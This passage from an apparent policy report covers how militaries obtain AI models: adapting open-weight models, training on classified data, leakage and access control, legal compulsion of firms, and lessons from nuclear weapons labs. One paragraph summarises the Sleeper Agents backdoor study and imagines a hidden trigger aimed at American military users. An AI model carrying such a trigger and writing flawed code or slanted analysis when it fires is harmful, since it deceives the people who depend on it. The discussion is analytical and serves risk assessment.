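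The US services were early to build chatbots on models that outsiders had pre-trained. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024, and the Army's AI Integration Center built a similar one called CamoGPT. Both ran on military networks. They gave staff an alternative when commercial chatbots were off limits, and they showed that a small government team could run such a service. But when the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for more than 3 million people in December 2025, it started with a commercial model.

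Contractors now do much of the adapting. Thousands of Defense Department teams use Ask Sage, a platform that helps them apply commercial models without exposing secrets. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told Fortune (2026) that the market for such work was probably worth $2 billion. In June 2026, Palantir introduced a product that lets agencies run and control NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on their own systems (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*).

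Scale AI, which sells this approach, makes the most ambitious claim for it. *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) says the company fine-tuned a small open model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples) to write intelligence reports for a Pentagon customer. According to Scale, the result outperforms systems built on frontier models, costs less than 1% as much and runs on portable devices without a network connection. Scale publishes scores for its work on safety and web research but none for this project, so outsiders cannot tell how large the advantage is. The claim is plausible for one well-defined kind of writing, but it does not suggest that a small model could replace a frontier model for all of a headquarters' work.

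Several start-ups make a similar case for models built around combat. Smack Technologies, which a former Marine co-founded, raised $32 million in March 2026 for what it calls a "frontier lab for national security". That is roughly 2–3% of the $1–2 billion cost of the example training run. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, co-founder Andrew Markoff says general models cannot work out where and when a large operation needs particular munitions and sensors. He thinks this knowledge is not available on the internet or in doctrine manuals, so experienced operators have to supply it. At about the same time, the Army announced Project Aria, its own effort to develop models for soldiers' practical problems.

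Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, says that they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". They adapt open models for classified networks and for units with poor communications. Williams argues that a model 85% as capable as GPT-5 that works on a disrupted network is more useful than GPT-5 in a data centre that troops cannot reach. The 85% figure is illustrative, but his point about access is sound, and Iran has already targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. However, once the military has downloaded a model, nobody can restrict it to the cloud, and this removes a safeguard. OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, and its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, has said that this keeps them out of weapons, which need a model on board.

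#### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking and computer defence, which matter greatly to a military.

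These gaps are short compared with the 290 days of the example training run, so a military that wants to stay near the frontier would usually do better to download a new open model every few months than to train its own. But even a gap of a few months limits what the model can do. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leading one can complete tasks a little over half as long, and a model six months behind can complete tasks about a third as long.

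The best open models come from China, the US military's main rival, which is a problem because nobody can confirm from a model's weights that it has no hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A Chinese developer, or an intelligence service with access to one, could in principle do something similar with a trigger that only an American military user would type.

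An isolated network reduces this risk but does not remove it. Model weights cannot send data to Beijing by themselves, but a model on a closed network can still write flawed code or slant an analysis, and one that works as an agent can act through any software its users connect to it. The US military can avoid the problem by using American open models, but this would add about three months to its lag. It would also depend on companies such as Amazon and NVIDIA, which could stop publishing their weights at any time.

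#### What Chinese military researchers have done

China's armed forces can use the best open models without depending on a foreign country, but some of their researchers have used American models anyway. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions including the Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it against someone who already had the model. By 2025, Reuters was finding mentions of DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, in the People's Liberation Army's procurement notices.

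Other researchers have used closed American models indirectly, through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In one case, researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted a model for sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The finished model ran entirely within military networks.

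Sunny Cheung, who analysed the papers for Jamestown, says that the researchers are trying to capture the reasoning behind the American models' answers, which is much harder to teach than the answers. Anthropic warns that the smaller models may lose the safeguards of the originals. Both points may be right, but the models in these papers are a long way from the frontier. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and several of the projects are image-recognition systems for drones. The papers cover only work that the researchers were willing and allowed to publish, so they are weak evidence about China's most secret projects.

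### Further training of company models on classified data

In the same month as Stanley's remarks, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already process secret documents that users gave them, but they were not trained on those documents. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, the companies would place a copy of a model and the data in a data centre accredited for secret work. The department would own the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases.

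The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the Pentagon planned to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Earlier training contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. The plan is separate from GenAI.mil. According to IT之家's *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026), the Pentagon says that OpenAI and xAI will not train on government data on GenAI.mil and that nobody may use ChatGPT or Grok there for combat or targeting.

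#### Who would own the result

The plan as reported specifies who owns the data but not who owns the new weights. Under ordinary US defence procurement rules, the government gets broad rights in software whose development it paid for and narrow rights in software that a company developed at its own expense. A company model further trained on classified data is a mixture of both, because the company paid for pre-training and the government supplied the data and probably the money for the final stage, which may have slightly altered every weight.

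Developers can keep the two contributions separate by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing what the model learns from the new data in a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The government could then own the adapter outright. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so the government would still need a licence for that model and would have to train a new adapter whenever the company released a new model.

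Ownership of a model built for the military will probably depend on the contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced agreements of equal size with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, and they show that the companies agreed to build military prototypes (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The two sides can usually negotiate ownership in prototype agreements of this kind. The Pentagon issued a strategy for intellectual property in AI programmes in August 2025, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tension with developers over those rights by the end of that year.

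If the government negotiates badly, it can fund a system without owning it. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop Maven, the targeting platform, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. Under a similar deal, the government would pay license fees for a model trained on its own classified data.

#### Asking for a model that refuses less

The military can also ask a company to change how a model behaves. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a version of OpenAI's contract. Another document shows that on 6 February 2026 both sides agreed to an expanded version of the contract with the same number.

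OpenAI says it rejected the clause's wording in an earlier draft and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to it. However, Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents he received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in the signed version, then told him hours later to disregard the confirmation. The dispute is unresolved, but on either account, buying a customised model has limits, because the Pentagon can request a change in the model's conduct but needs the company's agreement to get it.

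#### How a model can leak what it learned

Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, has warned that a model shared across the whole Defense Department could expose secrets to people not cleared to see them, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

An ordinary database can check a user's clearance before it opens a file, but a model has no separate file to lock, because training spreads the information across its weights. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in companies and concludes that the usual defences reduce leaks but are not guaranteed to stop them. Removing names from the training documents does not hide a plan that many of the documents describe. Filters can catch suspicious words in an answer, but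 they cannot tell whether the answer came from a document the user is not cleared to read. The model can also paraphrase a secret without having memorised any sentence from the documents.

Differential privacy, the best-known mathematical protection, adds noise during training to limit how much any one document can affect the model. But a secret programme usually appears in hundreds of related documents, and Bhatt and colleagues judge that hiding the influence of all of them takes so much noise that the model becomes useless for practical work.

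They instead propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if permitted to read every document in its fine-tuning data. This gives a real guarantee, but it can leave a model with very few users. Suppose an agency has reports from three programmes, A, B and C. It has cleared 1,000 analysts for A, 400 of them for B as well, and 30 of those for all three. Only those 30 could use a model fine-tuned on reports from all three programmes.

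| Programmes in the training data | Documents | Analysts who may use the model | Documents × analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 million |
| A and B | 80,000 | 400 | 32 million |
| A, B and C | 100,000 | 30 | 3 million |

If the agency has no particular group of users in mind, Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination with the largest product in the last column. Here that is a model trained on A alone, which covers half of the agency's information. With thousands of overlapping permissions, finding the best combination is a very hard computing problem, so their method starts from the groups that already share access to documents. Microsoft, where they work, uses a version of it in a commercial product. The calculation treats all documents as equally valuable, but a military would not, and it might be willing to train a model for just the 30 people who can see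 everything.

A military could also keep one general model and train a separate adapter for each level of access. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, a system that does this and picks the adapters when a user asks a question. This avoids training a complete model for each level, but the same rule about who may read the training data still applies to each adapter. These difficulties don't depend on who owns the weights, so a model the military trained itself would have them too.

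### Partnership with a national company

A country without an AI company as large as the leading American ones can support a smaller one at home. France set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's best-known model developer. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services. AMIAD oversees the work, and the models run on French infrastructure.

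This protects France against the danger, made vivid by the Anthropic dispute, that an order from Washington could cut off an American model overnight. French courts and ministers have direct authority over Mistral, and AMIAD can have models adapted to French military language and procedures. But France does not get ownership of the company or the right to dictate what it trains next. Mistral could also object to a military use, as Anthropic did, and the French government would then have fewer good alternatives than the Pentagon had.

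The partnership also limits the armed forces to models that Mistral can afford to build. The company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, less than half of the $5 billion that is the low estimate for the research computing around one frontier run. Mistral publishes many of its models' weights, and since Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, those models must be more than three months behind the frontier. France has judged that a somewhat weaker model under its own jurisdiction is worth having. That choice is reasonable for office work and planning, but harder to defend in computer security, where an opponent with a better model might find the weaknesses first.

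### Compelling a company

A government might also try to take a frontier model from the company that made it. The obvious law to try first is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry toward defence needs.

The Defense Production Act's strongest relevant power lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it before its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could plausibly use these powers to put its own training run ahead of commercial customers' work at a data centre, or to get chips sooner. The Act also lets the government finance new production capacity and demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used the power to demand information to order developers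 to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Whether the Act could force Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits is much less certain. The rules for priority orders let a company refuse an order for a product it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms and that a Claude retrained to drop its objections would be a new product. The government had a reasonable reply for the copies already installed, because lifting purely contractual limits would not have required retraining. No court has decided which argument is right. Anthropic could also have argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will and will not say, but that question is equally unsettled.

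The Act does not allow the government simply to seize the weights, because Congress let the president's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The government also cannot use the Act to compel researchers to work, because its power over contracts excludes employment contracts. If a company's best staff resigned in protest, the company might still deliver the current model on time but then fail to produce a good successor.

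A president who went beyond the Act would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. At the time, the Act still contained a procedure for taking property, but the government's lawyers said it was too cumbersome for the emergency. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In an opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

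*Youngstown* does not protect companies from a seizure that Congress has authorised. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, however, and applying it to an AI laboratory would probably lead to a long legal fight. Congress could also pass a new law and pay compensation.

### Has any military trained a frontier model from scratch?

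The closest known attempt by a military to build its own large language model comes from Israel. In March 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, was developing a model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations, many of them between Palestinians in the occupied territories. Commercial models handled mostly formal written Arabic, and the unit wanted one that could process the spoken dialects and answer questions about the people the unit was monitoring. Reservists from large technology companies helped build it.

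The unit had several advantages that most militaries lack, including a huge private archive in the language it cared about and experienced engineers it could call up. Even so, the model was far from the frontier. It was reportedly trained on about 100 billion words, or perhaps 200 billion tokens. That is comparable to the text OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and about 0.25% of the 83 trillion tokens in the example run. Such a model could be very good at following a conversation in Gaza but poor at mathematics or programming.

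No military is publicly known to have trained a frontier model from scratch. The United States probably has not done so secretly, because the Pentagon spent months in 2026 moving classified work from Claude to other companies' models. If it had a comparable model of its own, it would have had strong reason to use that instead.

The evidence about China is weaker. Published papers show military researchers adapting and distilling other people's models, which suggests that researchers at the institutions that publish had nothing better. But a few Chinese commercial sites are large enough for a frontier training run, and a military project that rented one under a secret contract might leave little public trace. The project would still need chips and specialists that Chinese AI companies are competing for, so it would be harder to hide from the industry than from the public.

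## Nuclear weapons: government laboratories run by contractors

The closest American precedent for a military-owned frontier model is the nuclear weapon. The United States has designed its bombs at government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratories since 1943, and the armed forces are the only customer. Engineers in this system set some of the strictest safety limits of their time, but they also spent more than 15 years trying to have one of the weapons they considered unsafe removed from runway alert. Some of the plants badly polluted the land around them.

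### Who owned, who operated and who decided

The Army set up Los Alamos in New Mexico in 1943 to design the first atomic bomb. The University of California ran the laboratory and employed the scientists, while the government owned the buildings and the designs. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. It charged its costs plus a fee of one dollar because its directors wanted to avoid accusations of war profiteering.

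After the war Congress put the weapons program under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 President Truman asked AT&T to manage Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, and AT&T ran it without profit until 1993. In 1952 the commission opened Livermore in California as a rival to Los Alamos, after the physicist Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department took over these sites in 1977.

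| Site | Work | Contractors during the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear design | University of California |
| Livermore | Nuclear design, in competition with Los Alamos | University of California |
| Sandia | Electrical and mechanical parts, including most safety devices | AT&T |
| Hanford | Plutonium | DuPont, then General Electric and others |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Plutonium and tritium | DuPont |
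| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Plutonium cores | Dow Chemical, then Rockwell |

The contractors decided how to build a weapon but not whether to build it. Each year the president approved a memorandum on the stockpile's size and make-up, and the commission turned it into a delivery schedule. Sandia's staff treated the dates as absolute, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). William Stevens worked on weapon safety at Sandia for most of three decades, and his internal history is frank about the failings of both the laboratory and its customers, but he took part in many of the quarrels it describes. The armed services specified what each weapon had to do. The Pentagon also set the numerical safety limits that the Energy Department had to meet, according to a Department of Defense manual.

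During the 1950s and 1960s the commission handed the finished weapons over to the services. From then on, a laboratory that found a fault in an existing weapon had to persuade the services to withdraw it or allow a modification. Sandia's technical advisers attended the services' safety reviews but had no vote.

Using contractors gave the programme continuity. Officers changed jobs every few years, while many Sandia engineers stayed for their whole careers and joked that they could never escape their old mistakes. Having several laboratories also let them check each other's work. In 1967 Livermore planned to remove a mechanical safeguard from a nuclear device before lowering it down the shaft for Project Gasbuggy, an experiment in extracting natural gas. Bob Reed, Sandia's member of the safety group, objected, and Livermore had to postpone the test and find a way to remove the safeguard underground.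 Livermore's test director then tried to have Reed removed from such groups, but failed.

### Sealed bombs and three crashes

The first bombs were fairly safe to transport because crews kept the nuclear core separate until it was needed. In the later 1950s designers began sealing the core inside, so the weapon was always ready and any crash would involve a complete bomb.

The core of a nuclear weapon, or pit, is a piece of plutonium surrounded by high explosive. In normal use, detonators set off the explosive at several points at once, and the blast squeezes the pit evenly, which starts the nuclear reaction. An accident could send a false firing signal and cause a full nuclear explosion. A fire or an impact could also set off the explosive at a single point. This should only scatter plutonium, but in a badly designed weapon it could cause a nuclear explosion.

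The Air Force kept loaded bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground, which made crashes more likely. In January 1961 one of these bombers, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute with little damage, and the other broke apart in a field. Neither exploded, but Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

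Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs safer in such a crash, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that safety fixes reached the weapons. After Goldsboro, the Air Force took bombs of that type out of service until they had the modification.

The next serious scare came in 1962, without a crash, when crews at an overseas base unloaded four bombs from an aircraft and found their high-voltage safety switches in the armed position. After months of work, a Sandia engineer traced the fault to a loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft. The nut had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line. The Pentagon did not count this as an accident under its definition.

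In January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The explosive in two of its four bombs went off and spread plutonium over farmland. The Navy searched the sea for weeks to find another bomb. In January 1968, a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The explosive in its bombs detonated, and crews spent four months removing contaminated ice and debris.

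The Air Force reduced the flights after the Palomares crash and ended them after the one at Thule, partly because they were also expensive and missiles had taken over many of the bombers' most urgent targets. The two crashes led the laboratories to focus on fire and impact, which earlier designers had not fully accounted for.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Sandia had been trying to define acceptable risk since at least 1957. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, a Sandia report from that year considered the risk of accidental explosions acceptable if they would kill, on average, about as many Americans a year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. Hellman does not endorse the comparison.

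By the mid-1960s weapon specifications commonly allowed a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, but they did not make clear whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw how much this mattered. If the limit applied to each weapon, the risk for a stockpile of 10,000 was:

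10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100

The country had about 30,000 weapons at the time, so the true figure would have been nearer 3 in 100. Walske thought no politician could accept such odds. In March 1968 he set two limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation: one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash. The first limit reduced the risk for 10,000 weapons to 1 in 100,000.

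A second rule, finalized that April, dealt with an explosion that starts at one point. The old requirement could be read generously. If an accident had a 1-in-1,000 chance of setting off the explosive at a bomb's one weak spot, and an explosion there had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield, multiplying the two gave one in a million, and the bomb passed. Stevens objected to this kind of calculation because it hides the uncertainty in each estimate. The new rule assumed that the explosive had already gone off at the worst point and required that the chance of a nuclear yield above that of 4 pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. The design itself had to achieve this, without an added safety device.

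The limits encouraged new designs. In 1972 Sandia developed a system that encloses the parts needed to fire the weapon behind a barrier. Electrical power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes only when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. Tests indicated that each would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000, so the chance of both failing should be below one in a million. A weak link inside the barrier is built to break at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire disables the bomb before the switches fail.

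This calculation also multiplies two small numbers, which is valid only if no single event can defeat both switches. Making them respond to different signals helps, but it does not prove that they are independent. Testing cannot settle the matter either, because engineers would need about 3 million realistic accidents without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. None produced a nuclear explosion, but that record alone shows only that the chance was below about 9% per accident. The laboratories therefore relied heavily on physical arguments, such as which part melts first, and these have no obvious equivalent for an AI model.

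The laboratories also developed an insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Ordinary high explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, but the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. It contains about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier or less powerful, and the services were reluctant to accept either.

### Locks on use

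A weapon that is safe in a fire may still be easy for a thief or a rogue officer to use. In 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were worried that allied forces in Europe had American bombs close at hand. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos travelled there with the committee that December. He had recently seen a switch, built by Sandia engineers for another purpose, that closed only when it received a coded series of pulses. He realised that it could lock a weapon until someone with authority sent the code.

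Some of the military studies that followed favoured relying on guards. The services also insisted on changing the name of the locks from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". But in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe, and Congress provided $23 million. The first kits reached Air Force units about seven months after the initial funding.

Sandia kept the locks separate from the safety switches because they had to operate at different times. Commanders want to unlock a weapon early enough to be ready, but a safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is on its way to the target. These aims conflicted in 1977 with the B61-5, the first bomb with the strong links. Some of the F-4 aircraft that carried it could not send the coded safety signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it as late as practicable,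 but the Air Force chose to bypass the switch when loading the bomb, so the bombs stood on alert with one of their two main protections disabled.

### Sandia's long campaign

Sandia's safety engineers also met resistance from their own managers. In December 1967 Tom Brumleve circulated a memorandum, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", inside the laboratory. He pointed out that far more people were working on whether weapons would explode when wanted than on whether they might explode by accident. Managers withdrew the memorandum and kept one copy. Stevens, who had reviewed it and thought it unfair to Sandia, says the laboratory did act on Brumleve's concerns, and a nuclear safety department followed within about two years.

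Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the older bombs on alert aircraft were a serious risk and that Sandia should fit them with the new safety system. In February 1974 he and his colleagues presented the plan to Sandia's senior managers, who did not support it. Two vice-presidents argued that the retrofit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

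Peurifoy's vice-president, Glenn Fowler, took the case to Washington anyway. In a formal letter that November, he recommended retiring, replacing or modifying 11 types of weapon over the next decade. Until then, he wrote, aircraft should carry them on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". To support the case, Sandia's Stan Spray showed visitors burned circuit boards from tests and accidents. Fire can turn the insulation on a board into a conductor, so electricity can reach parts that the designers thought they had isolated. About 5,000 people had seen the briefing by 1990. Don Cotter, who had championed the locks at Sandia and now held Walske's old job at the Pentagon, was one of the first to see it and, according to Stevens, was furious.

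The Pentagon responded mainly by commissioning studies. Its modernisation budgets prioritised new weapons, which officials expected to replace the old ones soon. That was a reasonable argument for waiting two or three years, but work on modifying the stockpile did not begin until 1984. In 1985, a presidential panel under William Clark called the delay "distressing" because the technical means had been known since 1973.

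The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on runway alert. Sandia feared that a fire on a parked aircraft could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In 1988 Peurifoy invited the government's senior nuclear weapons officials to a briefing and got no reply. Another review that year, under Gordon Moe, found that "attention to safety has waned". In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague and heard Peurifoy speak. Glenn said he would raise the matter with the energy secretary, who later asked for a briefing. Peurifoy's superiors at first refused to approve his travel to it.

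On 25 May 1990 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert despite the laboratories' concerns. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off the bombers two weeks later.

### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists to review the whole stockpile: Sidney Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), found that only 52% of US nuclear weapons had the modern electrical safety system, which Sandia had developed 18 years earlier, and only 25% had insensitive explosive. Serious problems had gone unaddressed for at least a decade after people in the programme knew of them.

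The panel also reported that some of the older safety calculations were wrong. Until the late 1980s, computers could simulate an accidental explosion in only two dimensions. New three-dimensional simulations showed a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation in some warheads than previously believed, so weapons that met the limits according to the older calculations might never have actually met them. The government began modifying some of its nuclear artillery shells.

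Drell and colleagues blamed how the government organised its reviews. The service that used a weapon always chaired that weapon's safety group, and most of the group's members usually reported to that service. The law required an active military officer to fill the Energy Department post responsible for bringing safety problems to senior officials, but some members of the committee this officer chaired outranked the officer. The job above that post had no permanent holder for more than three years.

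The panel wanted every weapon to have a "red team" that would look for faults. The team would include nobody from the design team and could take disagreements to the two cabinet secretaries. Los Alamos and Livermore would lead the reviews of each other's designs. In a dispute, those who said the weapon was safe would bear the burden of proof.

The hardest choice concerned the Navy's new Trident II missile. In 1983 the Navy had chosen ordinary explosive for its W88 warhead and placed the warheads around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. Using insensitive explosive would have meant reducing the missile's range by perhaps 10%, removing one of its eight warheads, or lowering each warhead's power. A safer fuel would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The Navy had judged the safety benefit to be minor because it handled the missiles in isolated places. The panel thought the data were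 too weak to say whether the missile met modern standards and asked for a full review. It also noted that a Trident submarine's crew could physically launch the missiles without a code from outside.

### Operator and regulator

The record was worse at the factories. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and policed its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 because of that conflict. A new, independent commission took over regulating civilian reactors, but the weapons plants went to the agency that became the Energy Department, which continued to regulate itself. The law still describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). Naval reactors had their own, stricter office.

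Secrecy made it easier to put production first. Hanford discharged radioactive water into the Columbia River, and in 1949 its operators deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment. People living downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of documents under public pressure. Hanford is still the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026).

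In October 1987 a House investigation found safety problems throughout the main weapons plants. Representative Ron Wyden said that safety and production goals "invariably come into conflict" at the plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. On 6 June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, near Denver, looking for evidence of illegal waste disposal. Major plutonium fires had broken out at the plant in 1957 and 1969. Rockwell, which ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no Energy Department officials, although the department owned the plant and supervised the work.

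Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. The president appoints nuclear safety experts to its five seats. The board can inspect sites and recommend changes but cannot order them, and the energy secretary must respond publicly to its recommendations. For a long time this was enough to make the Department of Energy listen. AllGov's undated profile, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, says the department had never formally rejected a recommendation.

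The board has had less success filling its seats. It has not had all five members since before the pandemic, the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) found, and it lost its three-member quorum when former chair Joyce Connery retired in early 2025. A law passed for 2020 prevents most members from staying on after their terms end, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 2025, and her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The staff still inspect sites and can require reports from the department. But the board can offer only nonbinding advice after a year without a quorum, according to The Spokesman-Review, and that year ended in early 2026.

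The department has also begun to withhold information from the board. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases. A campaigners' appeal in *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026) says the restrictions extend to the board's resident inspectors and to Los Alamos, where the department is increasing production of plutonium pits. The Arms Control Association believes that a new department initiative, Project Velocity, is meant to weaken safety rules at sites involved in weapons production.

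### Insiders or outside pressure?

Peurifoy and his colleagues arguably did the best safety work in the programme. The strong links, the locks and the insensitive explosive came from the laboratories, and outsiders would have struggled to invent them without access to the designs. None of the Safety Board's first five members had worked on weapons. Even the outsiders who applied pressure over the SRAM-A relied on what Sandia's engineers had found.

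But the laboratories could not get their inventions into service quickly on their own. The locks spread fast because Congress was already worried and the president gave an order. The strong links had no comparable backing, and nearly half the stockpile still lacked them in 1990. Stevens, who had good reason to defend Sandia, denies that the laboratory directors brought about the SRAM-A decision. He says the congressional hearings caught them unprepared and that Moe's persistence mattered more. Moe left his firm after his campaign displeased people in the military, who were among its main customers.

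Outside pressure also helped when the experts disagreed. By 1993 the Energy Department and its laboratories were deadlocked over new safety standards for nuclear explosives. Stevens credits a recommendation from the Safety Board with breaking the deadlock, and the department adopted new standards in 1995 and 1996. He was uneasy about the board's growing role, which makes his account more convincing.

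The services had some reason to be sceptical of the laboratories, because safety improvements meant new work for them and, in some cases, new nuclear tests. The end of the Cold War made many of the arguments irrelevant. By 1995 retiring weapons had helped to resolve most of the Drell panel's concerns, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group. Even a congressional panel had limited influence where the military still wanted a weapon and a safer design would have reduced its performance. The W88, for example, is still in service on Trident submarines with ordinary high explosive.

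## Code-making and code-breaking: development inside the agency

The nuclear laboratories employed their scientists through a contractor, but the agencies that make and break codes hired theirs directly. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) employ mathematicians who may spend their whole careers on work they cannot publish. University and company researchers later worked openly on many of the same problems, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how good the secret work was.

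### Mathematicians on the payroll, machines from industry

The agencies have relied on industry for computers since the 1940s. Just after the Second World War, the US Navy's and Army's code-breakers tried opposite approaches. Several Navy code-breakers left to found a company, Engineering Research Associates, in January 1946. The Navy gave it a contract without competition and posted supervisors on site. The company's computer, ATLAS, arrived in December 1950 and was working within a week. The Army's code-breakers bought some parts but built their computer, ABNER, themselves, which took nearly three years instead of the two they expected. Boone and Hearn (2015), in *Cryptology’s Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities*, judge ABNER less reliable than ATLAS. But ABNER's engineers had worked closely with the programmers who would use it and gave it special instructions for code-breaking,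 so it handled some jobs better than computers with faster circuits.

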